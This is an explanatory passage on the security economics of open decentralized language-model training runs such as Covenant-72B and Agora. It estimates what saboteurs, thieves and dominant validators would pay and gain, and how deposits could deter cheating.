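The papers on Covenant-72B and Agora describe no confirmed sabotage. In their 2025 paper, Lidin and colleagues say that scaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the influence of "byzantine peers" in practice. Their term covers peers who cause trouble by accident or while honestly trying to earn more, as well as attackers, and they describe no specific offender. Their 2026 paper mentions filtering out suspected copies but gives no number.

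Both open runs produced a working model, so no attack was strong enough to stop them. Weaker attacks could still have gone unnoticed among the unexplained timeouts in Agora or the unused updates in Covenant-72B. Both reports were written by the runs' organisers, and people whose run fails may never publish one. These two runs also don't show how an open run would fare if a competitor had a strong reason to stop it.

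### What an attacker pays and gains

Some attackers want the run to succeed, because someone gaming the rewards needs the payments to continue and a thief wants a model worth stealing. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) consider a thief who repeatedly leaves a pipeline run and rejoins under a new name to collect every stage of the model. They estimate that a thief with 1 per cent of the machines could succeed after about 12 reassignments if each stage has eight copies. A banned saboteur could return the same way, but needs only one position to corrupt a pipeline.

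An attacker may not have to spend much to rent enough machines. Filling two of the 20 places in a Covenant-72B round would require 16 B200 GPUs, which would cost about $1,500 a day at an assumed $4 per GPU per hour. Ten machines in Agora, two for each middle stage, would cost about $120 a day at an assumed 50 cents per machine per hour. These figures cover only rental, and the attacker would still have to secure the places.

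However, the damage may not be much larger than the attackers' own costs. Suppose 2 attackers make a run with 18 honest contributors take 1.2 times as long as those 18 would need alone. The extra computing costs the honest contributors as much as 3.6 of them would spend on a normal run, while the attackers spend as much as 2.4 would. Each dollar the attackers spend therefore costs the others $1.50. Attackers get more for their money if they value the delay itself or earn rewards for work that appears useful.

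Organisers can also demand a deposit and keep it if they catch someone cheating. *Can Blockchains Reliably Train Machine Learning Models?* (2023) works out when such penalties make honest reporting the best choice for validators. The same reasoning suggests that the deposit, multiplied by the chance of being caught, must exceed the gain from cheating. If organisers catch one cheat in ten, a deposit of just over $1,000 deters someone who would gain $100. But if delaying a rival is worth $50,000 to a saboteur, the deposit must exceed $500,000, far more than most volunteers could afford.

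Validators on Bittensor must already put tokens at risk. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most tokens at stake supplied the list of contributors whose updates counted. An attacker with enough money to become that validator could have influenced the whole run without training anything.
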